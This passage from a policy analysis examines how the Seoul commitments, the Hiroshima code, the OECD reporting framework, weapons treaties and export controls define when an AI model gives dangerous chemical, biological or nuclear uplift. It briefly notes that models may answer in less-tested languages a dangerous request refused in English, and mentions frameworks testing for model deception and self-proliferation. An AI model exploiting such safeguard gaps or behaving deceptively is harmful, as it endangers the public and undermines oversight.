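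Under paragraph VI, companies give staff the responsibility and resources to keep the first five promises. They also review their internal oversight, but the paragraph does not require an outside audit. In autumn 2026, six of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed another voluntary text at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. 유선희 (2026), in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*, reports that this text extends safety management to outside audits and supervision by company boards.

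### What a company may keep secret

Under paragraph VII, companies publish how they carry out the first six paragraphs. They may withhold information if they judge that publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

The exception for risk makes sense for detailed test results, as the similar limit in the White House commitments did. The threshold is much less sensitive, because publishing a promise not to guide beginners through making a known agent doesn't reveal how to make one. It is harder to decide whether the exception should cover test questions and pass marks. If a company publishes its threshold but withholds the pass mark, outsiders can't check whether the model has crossed the threshold.

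Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold a weapons threshold. Test results might show rivals how good a model is at biology, but they would probably gain little from knowing the threshold.

Companies should still share the details they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". A government might be able to check a threshold that the public cannot, if the company agrees that sharing is appropriate. Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing risks, judging the framework and checking that the company follows it. A company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so publicly.

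### Thresholds that can move

The introduction to the commitments lets companies change their "approaches" as the science develops, as long as they publish the changes and the reasons for them. This applies to everything in paragraphs I to VIII, including the thresholds and the promise not to deploy. Only the three general outcomes stay fixed. The outcome for risk management is that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks".

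The commitments set no notice period for changing a threshold and don't require anyone to approve the change. A company that found its new model above a threshold could raise the threshold, publish a reason and release the model. This would fit badly with paragraph IV, which refers to "pre-defined thresholds", but the company could reply that it had defined the new threshold before the release.

The signatories had good reason to want some flexibility, because a mistake in a first threshold could lead a company to block harmless models or release dangerous ones. In the UK government's announcement, Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised the commitments' emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". The duty to explain changes also gives critics a public record of them.

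The clause allows changes because of the state of the science. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also allowed them to reconsider some safeguards if competing developers did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic and OpenAI added that they would remain more cautious than those competitors. The Seoul text has no exception for competition, but it doesn't prevent a company from announcing one and explaining why.

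### The six questions

The Seoul text requires companies to answer some of the questions about the danger itself, all of which it leaves open.

| Question | Answer in the Seoul text | What each company should add |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons? | None named | Examples of intolerable situations, which may involve weapons |
| In whose hands? | No answer, beyond "foreseeable" misuse | Nothing, though an example will usually describe someone |
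| How much help? | No answer | A threshold that someone can assess |
| Compared with what? | No answer | Nothing |
| How much harm? | "Severe" and "intolerable", without definitions | Examples, and an explanation of how it chose the threshold |
| Who measures it? | The company, which considers outside tests "as appropriate" | An account of what outsiders do, "if at all" |

The Seoul commitments require companies to set thresholds for severe risks but let them choose which risks to include. Developers that follow the Hiroshima code have to consider CBRN risks, though the code does not require a threshold. A company that accepts both texts could hardly avoid setting a CBRN threshold, because it has promised to pay attention to these weapons and few risks are more clearly severe. The UK government described the Seoul commitments as building on the Hiroshima code, but the commitments do not refer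 to the code, so a company that signed only at Seoul has not promised to consider CBRN risks specifically.

Neither text specifies what a company should compare its model with. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for the danger of always comparing with the latest models. A company can avoid this danger by comparing with the tools that existed on a fixed date, such as 2023, but it may then be at a disadvantage if rivals are less careful. The Seoul commitments allow either comparison. Their footnote arguably obliges a company to state which it has chosen, since nobody can assess whether a model gives too much extra help without knowing what the model is being compared with.

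## Did governments define the danger themselves, at Seoul or in the weapons treaties?

At the AI Seoul Summit, governments came closer to a definition than the G7 or the companies had. In paragraph 1.3 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons or "their means of delivery". They planned to develop this into proposals for shared thresholds within nine months. They also cited two weapons treaties and a UN resolution, which define some of the same terms.

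### "Meaningfully assist"

The ministers described a capability, so a tester can at least try to find out whether a model has it. The capability covers help with "advancing" the development, production, acquisition or use of a weapon. That would include advice on spraying for someone who already has a culture of dangerous bacteria. It would also include help for someone who gets one step closer to a weapon and then gives up, because "advancing" doesn't require success.

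The ministers also wanted to measure capabilities "in context and without appropriate mitigations", which suggests that testers should judge a model with its safeguards off. The Hiroshima code leaves open whether safeguards should be on or off during testing.

The Seoul ministerial statement omits radiological and nuclear weapons. All the G7 countries agreed to it, although their leaders had included all four kinds of weapon in the Hiroshima code seven months earlier. The ministers did not give a reason. They may have thought that a model adds little to either threat because know-how is not the main obstacle.

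Paragraph 1.3 of the Seoul ministers' statement also omits states. It names only non-state actors, whereas the Hiroshima code covers them among others. A model that helped a government restart a secret chemical weapons programme would fall outside the paragraph.

The main difficulty is that the ministers did not define "meaningfully". Suppose a beginner has a 1% chance of growing a certain virus with a search engine and a 3% chance with a model. The model triples the chance, but the beginner will still almost certainly fail. Or suppose a trained chemist who would have succeeded anyway finishes in two months instead of six. One evaluator could call both kinds of help meaningful and another could call neither meaningful, and both judgments would be equally consistent with paragraph 1.3. The paragraph also doesn't specify what to compare the model with, or how many people a weapon would have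 to harm.

The ministers divided responsibility for evaluating models among several parties. Governments would promote "credible external evaluations" of models developed in their countries. Their AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, would share evaluation data and work on common testing guidelines. But the ministers reaffirmed "the particular responsibility of developers" for safety, and they did not assign anyone the final decision on whether a model has the capability.

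### The promise of shared thresholds

In paragraph W3 of the statement, ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds and define dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025. A single discussion paper would have met that commitment. The UK government announced something stronger, with countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* likewise reported that they would agree on thresholds collectively.

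Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, explained that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set a lower level, at which a risk becomes severe and the model needs safeguards. With the governments' threshold in place, companies could still have disagreed about how much risk to accept, but they would have shared a starting point for what counts as a severe biological risk.

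Before the Paris summit, the think tank CFG reminded governments of the plan. Its *AI risk thresholds* argues that international thresholds are important for assessing risk in other safety-critical industries.

By then the United Kingdom and South Korea, which had hosted the Seoul summit, had both been through political changes. The United Kingdom elected a new government in July 2024, and South Korea's parliament impeached the president in December. The United States changed administrations three weeks before the Paris meeting. How much this mattered is hard to know, but the ministers at Seoul had not named an office or official to continue the work through such changes.

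### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gave delegates the text of the summit's declaration in advance. In the declaration, the signatories "note the voluntary commitments" made at the earlier summits and promise further work on risks to information integrity, but they do not mention weapons or thresholds. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, and a British spokesperson complained that the declaration did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security.

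Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accuses the organisers of ignoring the Seoul promises entirely. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the programme left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised safety frameworks. Both are opinion pieces by people who wanted a summit about safety, but the declaration supports their criticism on thresholds. Governments did keep another Seoul promise, to back a scientific report on AI risks. The report appeared shortly before the summit, but the organisers gave it only a side event. It reviews the evidence and doesn't set a threshold.

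The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further from the subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the series shifted from the existential risks of frontier AI to AI's real-world impact. The main themes of the AI Impact Summit declaration (2026) include skills, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. Its passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and welcomes a shared online collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. That collection could include a common test for weapons risks, but the declaration doesn't call for one, and it doesn't mention weapons or thresholds.

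The New Delhi declaration is backed by 87 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, the United Kingdom and the United States, compared with 27 for the Seoul statement. Some of these governments accuse one another of breaking the weapons treaties, so they would probably have struggled to agree on a detailed passage about weapons.

The separate promises that companies made in New Delhi don't cover weapons either. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen joined global firms in two commitments. They will publish anonymised findings on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and productivity, and they will strengthen tests of how models perform in different languages and settings. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, notes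 that the summit was the first of the series in the Global South, which helps explain the choice of subjects. Although the companies did not make it an aim, testing in more languages could help reduce weapons risks, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developers tested less.

### Digital ministers and weapons experts in the G7

The G7 digital ministers (2026) mentioned weapons misuse again in their Paris declaration of May, but did not return to the Seoul plan. They also promised talks on the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". If companies' frameworks were easier to compare, outsiders could see which company had the strictest threshold, but the companies would still choose the thresholds.

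The chair's statement from the ministers' October meeting doesn't set a threshold either. 春夏冬 reports that the ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release, and called for a common approach to identifying risks and sharing information about incidents. They preferred to use existing bodies, such as standards organisations and an international network of government AI testing institutes. A month earlier, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had mentioned talks with other countries about creating a new AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

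The closest successor to the Seoul plan is the declaration of 9 November 2026, in which six governments and a group of companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Of the six, Canada, France and the Netherlands had also agreed to the Seoul statement. In the text on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, the signatories promise to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. They also plan a public repository, which could contain testing protocols. This would help researchers compare results from different laboratories. But the first signatories did not include the American or British governments, Google or Meta.

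The G7 also leads the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, which the leaders of the G8 (the G7 countries and Russia) founded in 2002. The partnership has 31 members and works on all four kinds of CBRN weapon. The G7's senior arms control officials meet separately as the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2025). In August 2025 they listed AI among technologies that bring both benefits and security threats, alongside drones, quantum computing, robotics and biotechnology. They promised to reduce the risks partly through the Global Partnership's programmes, but did not describe what an AI model would have to do to become a threat.

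Two months earlier, the Global Partnership's Canadian presidency had held a workshop for weapons experts, technology companies and academics. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), a summary of the workshop, says that "little has been done to date" to develop effective programmes for technologies of this kind. It recommends a two-part risk framework, one part to set the Global Partnership's own priorities and the other to help technology companies assess risks. Small start-ups may need the help most, because they may not realise that their products could be useful to someone seeking a weapon. The summary also warns against open "hackathons", which work well in ordinary cybersecurity but could create new dangers if the public searched for ways to misuse a model. A rapporteur wrote the summary, and it does not represent any government's policy.

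The digital ministers don't seem to have drawn much on these specialists. The October statement lists four existing G7 channels that could help coordinate work on frontier AI, one for digital policy and three for cybersecurity. The Global Partnership and the non-proliferation directors are not on the list, although the ministers had just named chemical, biological and radiological misuse as a risk.

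### What makes something a weapon

The ministers at Seoul affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004. The companies also agreed that their thresholds should align with international agreements. A new definition would be unnecessary if those agreements already settled what counts as dangerous help from an AI model.

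Both conventions define a weapon mainly by its purpose, a test lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The Biological Weapons Convention bars states from ever developing or keeping biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and their types and quantities fit that purpose.

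Under this criterion, a few vials of botulinum toxin in a clinic are medicine, while a freezer full of it in a violent sect's compound is a weapon. Chlorine, which is used to purify drinking water, becomes a chemical weapon when a barrel of it is dropped on a town. The criterion also covers agents that nobody has invented yet, as does the wording of the Hiroshima code.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. A chemical that isn't on any schedule, such as chlorine, can still count as a weapon. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total. A state doesn't have to declare a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for medical or other research. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which industry uses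 in large amounts to make plastics, so states must declare a plant only if its output reaches 30 tonnes a year.

Nearly every government has agreed on these precise thresholds. Inspectors can weigh a chemical, but they have no comparable unit for measuring advice. The lists also change slowly. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, more than a year after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury.

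### The bans on helping others

The rules on assistance look more useful for AI. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may never "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. "Anyone" includes a terrorist, and "in any way" surely includes advice. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from transferring biological weapons to any recipient, but its ban on other assistance is narrower and mentions only help to states, groups of states and international organisations.

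Both treaties bind only states, so each state must apply the bans to people and firms through its own laws. Under such laws, liability for helping someone usually depends on what the helper knew or intended. American criminal law, for example, forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans to use it for one. A chemistry lecturer would not break that law merely because a former student turned out to be a terrorist.

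UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which binds all UN members, deals directly with non-state actors. States must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they must have "appropriate effective" laws against making such weapons or assisting those who try. Each government decides which laws are appropriate.

A footnote to the resolution defines three terms. A non-state actor is any individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", regardless of skill. "Related materials" include technology on national control lists that someone could use for these weapons. "Means of delivery" are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to deliver the weapons. This last definition is narrow enough to exclude the plastic bags and umbrellas that Aum Shinrikyo used to release sarin on the Tokyo subway. If the ministers at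 Seoul meant "means of delivery" in this sense, advice on building a hand-held sprayer would count only as help with using a weapon.

The Security Council did not define the weapons themselves, and it left out radiological ones. No treaty bans radiological weapons as a class. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed one in 1979, but negotiators never completed it. A 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism does make it a crime to possess radioactive material, but again only if the person intends to kill, cause serious injury or do substantial damage.

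### Export controls and public knowledge

Export controls come closest to regulating knowledge. Governments coordinate them through informal groups, such as the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, and each country then writes the agreed lists into its own law. The lists cover materials and equipment, such as fermenters that hold 20 litres or more. They also cover "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Emailing the production plans for such a fermenter can require a licence, just as shipping one can.

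These controls exempt information in the public domain, which anyone may pass on without restriction, and basic scientific research, which aims mainly at new knowledge rather than a practical goal. Without these exemptions, a scientist might need a licence to post a textbook abroad or publish an ordinary paper.

It can be hard to decide whether even a single paper is exempt from export controls as basic research. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A court agreed in 2013 that the exemption did not apply, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling the issue. An AI model can discuss thousands of such papers and combine them in answers that no official has seen.

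Under the public-domain exemption, model weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download generally fall outside the controls. A company that keeps its weights secret could still need a licence to send them abroad, even though it has far more control over misuse. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that restricted exports of some model weights, but it also exempted published ones. The rule's threshold was the amount of computing used in training, which does not measure how much a model could help with weapons. The government announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

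Many countries also require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that the buyer wants it for a weapons programme. This rule suits a pump seller with a suspicious customer, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot with millions of users, because the company rarely knows what any of them intends.

### Why these rules do not settle how much help is too much

The purpose test works badly on general-purpose models because nearly all of them have peaceful purposes, such as writing software, summarising documents and tutoring students. Such a model is neither a toxic chemical nor a biological agent, and nobody designed it for use with a munition. It would pass the test even if it could guide a beginner through making sarin. A model that an army trained specifically to design new nerve agents would be different, because developing chemical weapons is already illegal.

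A user may well have a criminal purpose, but that doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a model. The law on assistance mostly deals with blame after someone has given help, whereas a developer has to apply a threshold before release, when it has no particular user in mind and intends no harm.

Read literally, "in any way" could forbid all help. That is reasonable for knowing help to a terrorist, but governments have never read the treaties as forbidding unwitting help too, which would ban chemistry textbooks, university courses and search engines along with AI models. Both conventions also protect scientific exchange for peaceful purposes, and the Biological Weapons Convention calls for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. A government that restricted what models may explain about microbiology would have to reconcile the restriction with that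 duty.

### The case that the treaties supply a usable core

Defenders of the existing rules could reply that a definition doesn't have to come from a single text. The ministers at Seoul left several gaps, and the weapons rules could fill some of them.

| Question | The ministers at Seoul | What existing rules could add |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons? | Chemical and biological | The general purpose criterion, with lists of chemicals and pathogens as examples |
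| In whose hands? | Non-state actors | Any individual or group without lawful state authority; no level of skill |
| How much help? | "Meaningfully assist" | Nothing for unwitting help |
| Compared with what? | No answer | Information already in the public domain |
| How much harm? | "Severe" | A quantity with no peaceful justification, as a rough substitute |
| Who measures it? | Institutes, outside evaluators and developers | International inspectors for chemicals, but no inspectors for biology |

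Governments could combine these pieces into a workable threshold. A model would cross the threshold if it substantially raised the chance that a person or group without state authority could make a listed agent, in a quantity with no peaceful justification, compared with using published information alone. Governments would still have to put a figure on "substantially", but laboratories using this threshold would at least test for the same agents and against the same baseline. The general purpose criterion could still cover agents that are not on any list.

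Export controls exempt a fact once it is public, however hard it is to find or understand. A model might give a user a great deal of help with exempt facts alone, for example by finding forty of them in forty papers, putting them in the right order and explaining why the user's last attempt failed. Checking whether each sentence of an answer already appears somewhere would miss most of that help, so testers would have to compare what people can achieve with the model and what they can achieve with the published papers.

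The case is fairly strong for chemistry. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed schedules, an international organisation with inspectors, and a scientific advisory board that reports on new technology. A government that wanted a common AI threshold for chemical weapons could take the agents from the schedules and ask the board to advise on the tests.

The case is weaker for biology, where developers have worried most that their models could meaningfully help beginners. The Biological Weapons Convention has no list of agents, no inspectors and no comparable scientific board. In August 2025 the G7's non-proliferation directors called a science and technology mechanism for the convention "long over-due".

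## What does the OECD reporting framework ask companies about these risks?

Governments at Seoul planned shared thresholds but did not produce them, so companies have set their own. The OECD asks about these thresholds in its questionnaire on the Hiroshima code. It did not mention CBRN risks in version 1, which opened in February 2025. In version 2.0, launched in May 2026, it mentions them once, as an example in a tick-box, and still leaves each company to decide when a risk becomes unreasonable.

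### Who may answer, and what the OECD publishes

Under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), the OECD accepts reports from organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI systems in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that have accepted the OECD's recommendation on AI (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). China meets none of these conditions, so the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments cannot take part.

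The entry requirement within those countries is easy to meet, because the OECD's definition of an AI system covers almost any software that infers predictions, content or decisions from its inputs. The first 25 reports included ones from OpenAI, Google, a preparatory school in South Korea and a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees.

Both versions have the same seven sections. A company would normally describe a weapons threshold in the first, which covers identifying and evaluating risks. The others cover risk management and security, public reporting, internal governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

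The OECD publishes each report in full and warns readers that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the contents beforehand. It tells organisations to leave out confidential or sensitive information. This rule is sensible for information about weapons, because the OECD would not remove a dangerous detail from a company's account of its tests. Thresholds are rarely that sensitive, so companies can usually still state them. The OECD may also ask for supporting information, which it keeps private, and organisations must attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge.

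### From an open question to a tick-box

Version 1, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions, and all but one call for a written answer. Version 2.0, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups and long checklists. The table compares the parts most relevant to weapons.

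| Subject | Version 1 (February 2025) | Version 2.0 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | How the organisation defines or classifies them, "such as unreasonable risks" | Five boxes, one of which gives CBRN thresholds as an example |
| Thresholds | No question | How the organisation defines the point at which a severe risk is "unreasonable" |
| Testing | How it tests whether a system is fit to leave the development stage | A list of methods, including red-teaming by staff and by outsiders |
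| Outside experts | Whether and how it uses them | Also whether a national AI safety institute takes part |
| Decision to release | No separate question | Who decides, on what evidence and with which safeguards |
| Public documents | Whether they include test results and a system's limitations | Also whether they include "indicative thresholds associated with systemic risks" |

The word "unreasonable" in version 1 comes from the Hiroshima code, which doesn't define it either. The OECD did not carry over the code's list of risks. It asked about harmful bias, copyright, privacy and insider threats by name, but not weapons. A company could therefore answer all 39 questions without mentioning CBRN, and two of the leading developers did so.

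In version 2.0, the first question includes a box for organisations that have set "dangerous capability thresholds" beyond which a model needs safeguards. The OECD gives CBRN, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy as examples. Because one box covers all of these, a tick doesn't show which thresholds a company has set. A company with a threshold for hacking but none for weapons would tick the same box as one with a separate threshold for each of the four kinds of weapon.

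The OECD could have been more specific about these risks, as it was about copyright. Version 2.0 of its framework has eight boxes for ways to make sure training data is lawful, including consulting a lawyer.

Another box under the first question is for organisations that follow an outside framework, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company that ticks it should name the framework. If the framework defines weapons risks, readers can then look up a definition the company did not write.

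### One question that joins the two texts

The most important addition is question 1A, in which the OECD asks how an organisation defines the thresholds at which "severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". Most of that wording follows the Seoul commitments, but the OECD replaced "intolerable" with "unreasonable", the Hiroshima code's word.

A footnote cites the Seoul commitments as a source of capability thresholds, and two general risk standards as sources of thresholds based on the severity of harm, meaning its impact, scale and reversibility.

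Question 1A goes further than the Hiroshima code, which doesn't require thresholds. A developer that accepted the code but never signed the Seoul commitments now has to explain in public how it decides that a risk is too great. The explanation doesn't have to mention weapons, because question 1A itself names no type of risk.

Companies can also avoid stating a threshold. An organisation that "does not use formal thresholds" may instead describe its policies, decision criteria or governance processes. This is reasonable for a company that uses AI to plan train timetables and doesn't need a threshold for nerve agents, but the OECD gives the same option to companies that train the most capable models. A Seoul signatory could therefore satisfy the OECD by describing a review committee, even if it had broken its Seoul promise to set thresholds.

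The OECD also invites organisations to give examples of situations in which their systems could, "in your assessment", pose an unreasonable or intolerable risk. The Seoul text has a similar but firmer request, using "should" where the OECD's version 2.0 uses "may".

Like the Hiroshima and Seoul texts, question 1A does not specify what a company should compare its model with. Two companies could therefore publish identical answers about whether their models help novices, even though one compared its model with a search engine and the other with a rival's latest chatbot.

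Question 2A, on the decision to release a model, may be more revealing. The OECD treats release as a separate decision, which the Seoul text does not, and asks who has the authority to make it and what evidence they need. A full answer would show whether anyone outside the product team can stop a launch because of the model's results on a weapons-risk test.

### What four leading developers wrote about weapons

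Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in April 2025. All four were answering version 1 of the reporting framework and had safety frameworks they could have quoted. According to a table compiled by Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft's report has 60 pages, OpenAI's 30, Google's 28 and Anthropic's 10.

Microsoft gives the clearest definition. It treats CBRN weapons as one of three "tracked high-risk capabilities", along with offensive hacking and advanced autonomy. It describes the risk as a model that could give "significant capability uplift" to an actor who wants to develop and deploy such a weapon. This covers all four kinds of weapon and any kind of actor. Microsoft's answer doesn't explain how much uplift is significant, or compared with what. It's also not entirely clear whether "develop and deploy" covers a model that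 could help someone build a weapon but not use it.

Microsoft says it may release models rated low or medium risk if they have appropriate safeguards. Models rated high or critical risk need further review and protection before release. The company promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

OpenAI lists a model's ability to assist with "chemical and biological attacks" as an example of a risk to public safety and national security. It uses the term CBRN only when describing its research on measuring such risks, where one of its links leads to work on biological threats. OpenAI classifies risks as acceptable, needing mitigation or unacceptable by comparing them with "defined risk thresholds", but it doesn't state those thresholds in its answer. For the most serious capabilities, it refers to its safety framework, under which a model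 rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release and one rated "Critical" needs them before further development.

In its report, Google explains how its thresholds work without mentioning CBRN. Its framework has "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse and for deception by the model. Google runs "early warning evaluations", with an alert set low enough to go off before a model reaches one of these levels. Its examples of the risks it tests for are self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself), hacking, harm to children and persuasion. Google's framework does include a level for CBRN weapons, so anyone who read only the report would underestimate how much Google had committed to.

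Anthropic's report doesn't mention CBRN either, because Anthropic answers most of the questions with one sentence referring readers to its website. For the question on defining risks, it refers them to the "Risk Identification" section. In that section, which is part of a document on its voluntary commitments, Anthropic writes that it has adopted capability thresholds for CBRN weapons.

References like these save a company from writing the same thing twice, and they spare readers a summary that might be less exact than the original. But a company can change a web page after the date of its report. A later version of Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes a separate framework for complying with a Californian law, so someone who follows the reference today may not find the text that Anthropic meant in April 2025. The OECD doesn't require companies to provide copies of the linked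 material. About a third of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues reviewed linked extensively to outside sources.

Nine of the 24 reports come from Japanese companies, the largest national group. These companies include the telecoms operators NTT, KDDI and SoftBank, the technology groups Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, and the AI specialist Preferred Networks. Their reports are fairly short, at 10 to 18 pages. Several of the companies develop their own language models, but no Japanese company has signed the Seoul commitments. The OECD questionnaire therefore matters more for them than for Microsoft or Google, which had already promised to publish thresholds elsewhere.

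### The OECD's analysis of the first round

In September 2025 the OECD published Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), an analysis of 20 of the reports. This descriptive study compiles what organisations wrote under each of the seven headings and presents the results as preliminary. Version 1 had no question on thresholds, so the study had no comparable set of thresholds to analyse.

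According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), larger developers tend to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrate on specific risks and often inform clients through their contracts. This division of labour works for CBRN risks as long as only large companies train the most capable models, but it would work badly if a small company released a very capable model and considered only its clients' needs.

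The OECD (2025) also reported that many organisations were developing more sophisticated tests, including adversarial testing and using AI tools to study how models behave. This is encouraging, but even with better tests, companies still have to decide which results should stop a release.

Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributes the wide variation among the reports partly to the unstructured form. Companies had told the OECD that they were unsure whether to describe the whole organisation or particular AI systems. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the 24 reports described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one was mainly about specific models. Because a weapons threshold applies to a model, a company that writes only about its general practices can describe a threshold in detail without saying whether any of its models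 has crossed it.

### Smaller firms and the second round

The OECD simplified version 2.0 for smaller firms, and organisations from seven countries tried it out before its launch. Microsoft, which now answers the framework's questions, says it also contributed to the informal task force that developed the new version, according to IT Brief Australia.

Respondents begin by stating whether they develop models, build applications on them, or only use them. The OECD marks which questions it recommends for each role, and many questions have a "not applicable" box. A firm that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's model can skip much of the form. It usually depends on the model's developer to test for weapons risks, and is unlikely to be able to run its own laboratory trial with novices.

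Tick-boxes also make reports easier to compare, which was hard to do in the first round and was its main weakness, but some detail is lost. Under version 1, Microsoft wrote out its definition of CBRN risk in answer to the first question. Under version 2.0, it can answer that question with a tick, and readers depend on question 1A for the definition.

The OECD published 31 second-round reports on 2 October 2026 and four more by 19 November. Its list doesn't give the version of the questionnaire, but the reports came out at least four months after version 2.0 was launched, so most of them probably use that version. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI, Fujitsu, NEC and NTT all submitted reports. So did many organisations with little reason to consider chemical weapons, such as RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. The OECD plans to analyse the reports it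 received by 1 September.

According to the OECD, Amazon and Mistral AI were among the companies that had pledged to use version 2.0, but neither had a new report listed at the end of November. Only six of the 20 Seoul signatories have ever reported: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those that have not include Meta, Nvidia, Samsung and xAI. Participation has grown mostly among firms that use AI or build on other companies' models, but the CBRN risk comes mainly from a small number of developers, several of which do not participate.

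### How much reporting achieves without verification

Organisations that took part in the first round reported several internal benefits, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry describes the process as a way to build skills and coordinate work within an organisation. Bogen and colleagues suggest that reporting may prompt firms with less mature processes to improve their risk management, and give more experienced firms an occasion to bring their teams together. This is plausible because, to answer question 2A properly, someone has to find out who can stop a release, which may not be obvious in a large company.

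However, most of this evidence comes from organisations that volunteered, so it includes little from firms that saw no point in reporting. Bogen and colleagues tried to correct for this by also surveying researchers, policymakers and companies that had not reported. They conclude that the framework is promising but that public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure thorough risk management, and they recommend stronger verification. None of the benefits that participants reported is specific to weapons, and better coordination between teams, for example, does not prevent a company from setting its CBRN threshold too high.

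Bogen and colleagues describe a separate study in which University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations, most of them Japanese. Companies objected when the researchers proposed a system for ranking or scoring the reports.

The existing rules also give companies a reason to be vague, because an organisation can lose its listing if its actions don't match its report. Suppose a company reports that it will not release a model that more than doubles novices' success at growing a certain virus. If a leaked test shows that success tripled and the company released the model anyway, it has clearly contradicted its report. A company that had promised to avoid "significant uplift" could reply that it did not consider the increase significant. The more precise company runs a greater risk of losing its listing and gains little in return, since few customers choose a chatbot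 based on how precisely its developer defines such limits.

Verification would solve this problem only if the definitions also improved. An auditor could confirm that Microsoft tested a model, rated it and held the reviews it had described. But to judge whether the model's uplift was significant, the auditor would need to know what Microsoft means by "significant". Some other facts would be easier to check at present. For example, if a company ticks the box for involving a national AI safety institute, the institute can confirm whether it took part.

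The reports have some value even without an audit, because each is a dated public statement in the company's name that journalists, customers and former employees can compare with what the company does. The OECD could make the reports more informative, without setting a threshold, by asking model developers which of the four kinds of weapon they test for, whether their test subjects are novices or trained scientists, and what help the comparison group receives.

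## What definitions have the companies written?

Most companies define dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks, not in the reports they send to the OECD. The largest developers say fairly clearly in their frameworks which weapons and which people worry them. None of the framework versions in the table below gives a figure for how much a model may raise an attacker's chance of success.

The newest of these texts is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026). The other entries date from 2025 and come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April), xAI's Risk Management Framework (August), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September), the frameworks that Meta, Amazon and Cohere published in February, and the definition that Microsoft gave the OECD in April. Companies revise these documents often, so some of the 2025 wording may no longer be in force.

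| Company | Which weapons? | In whose hands? | How much help? | Compared with what? | How much harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Chemical, biological | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly help" | No answer | "Catastrophic damages" |
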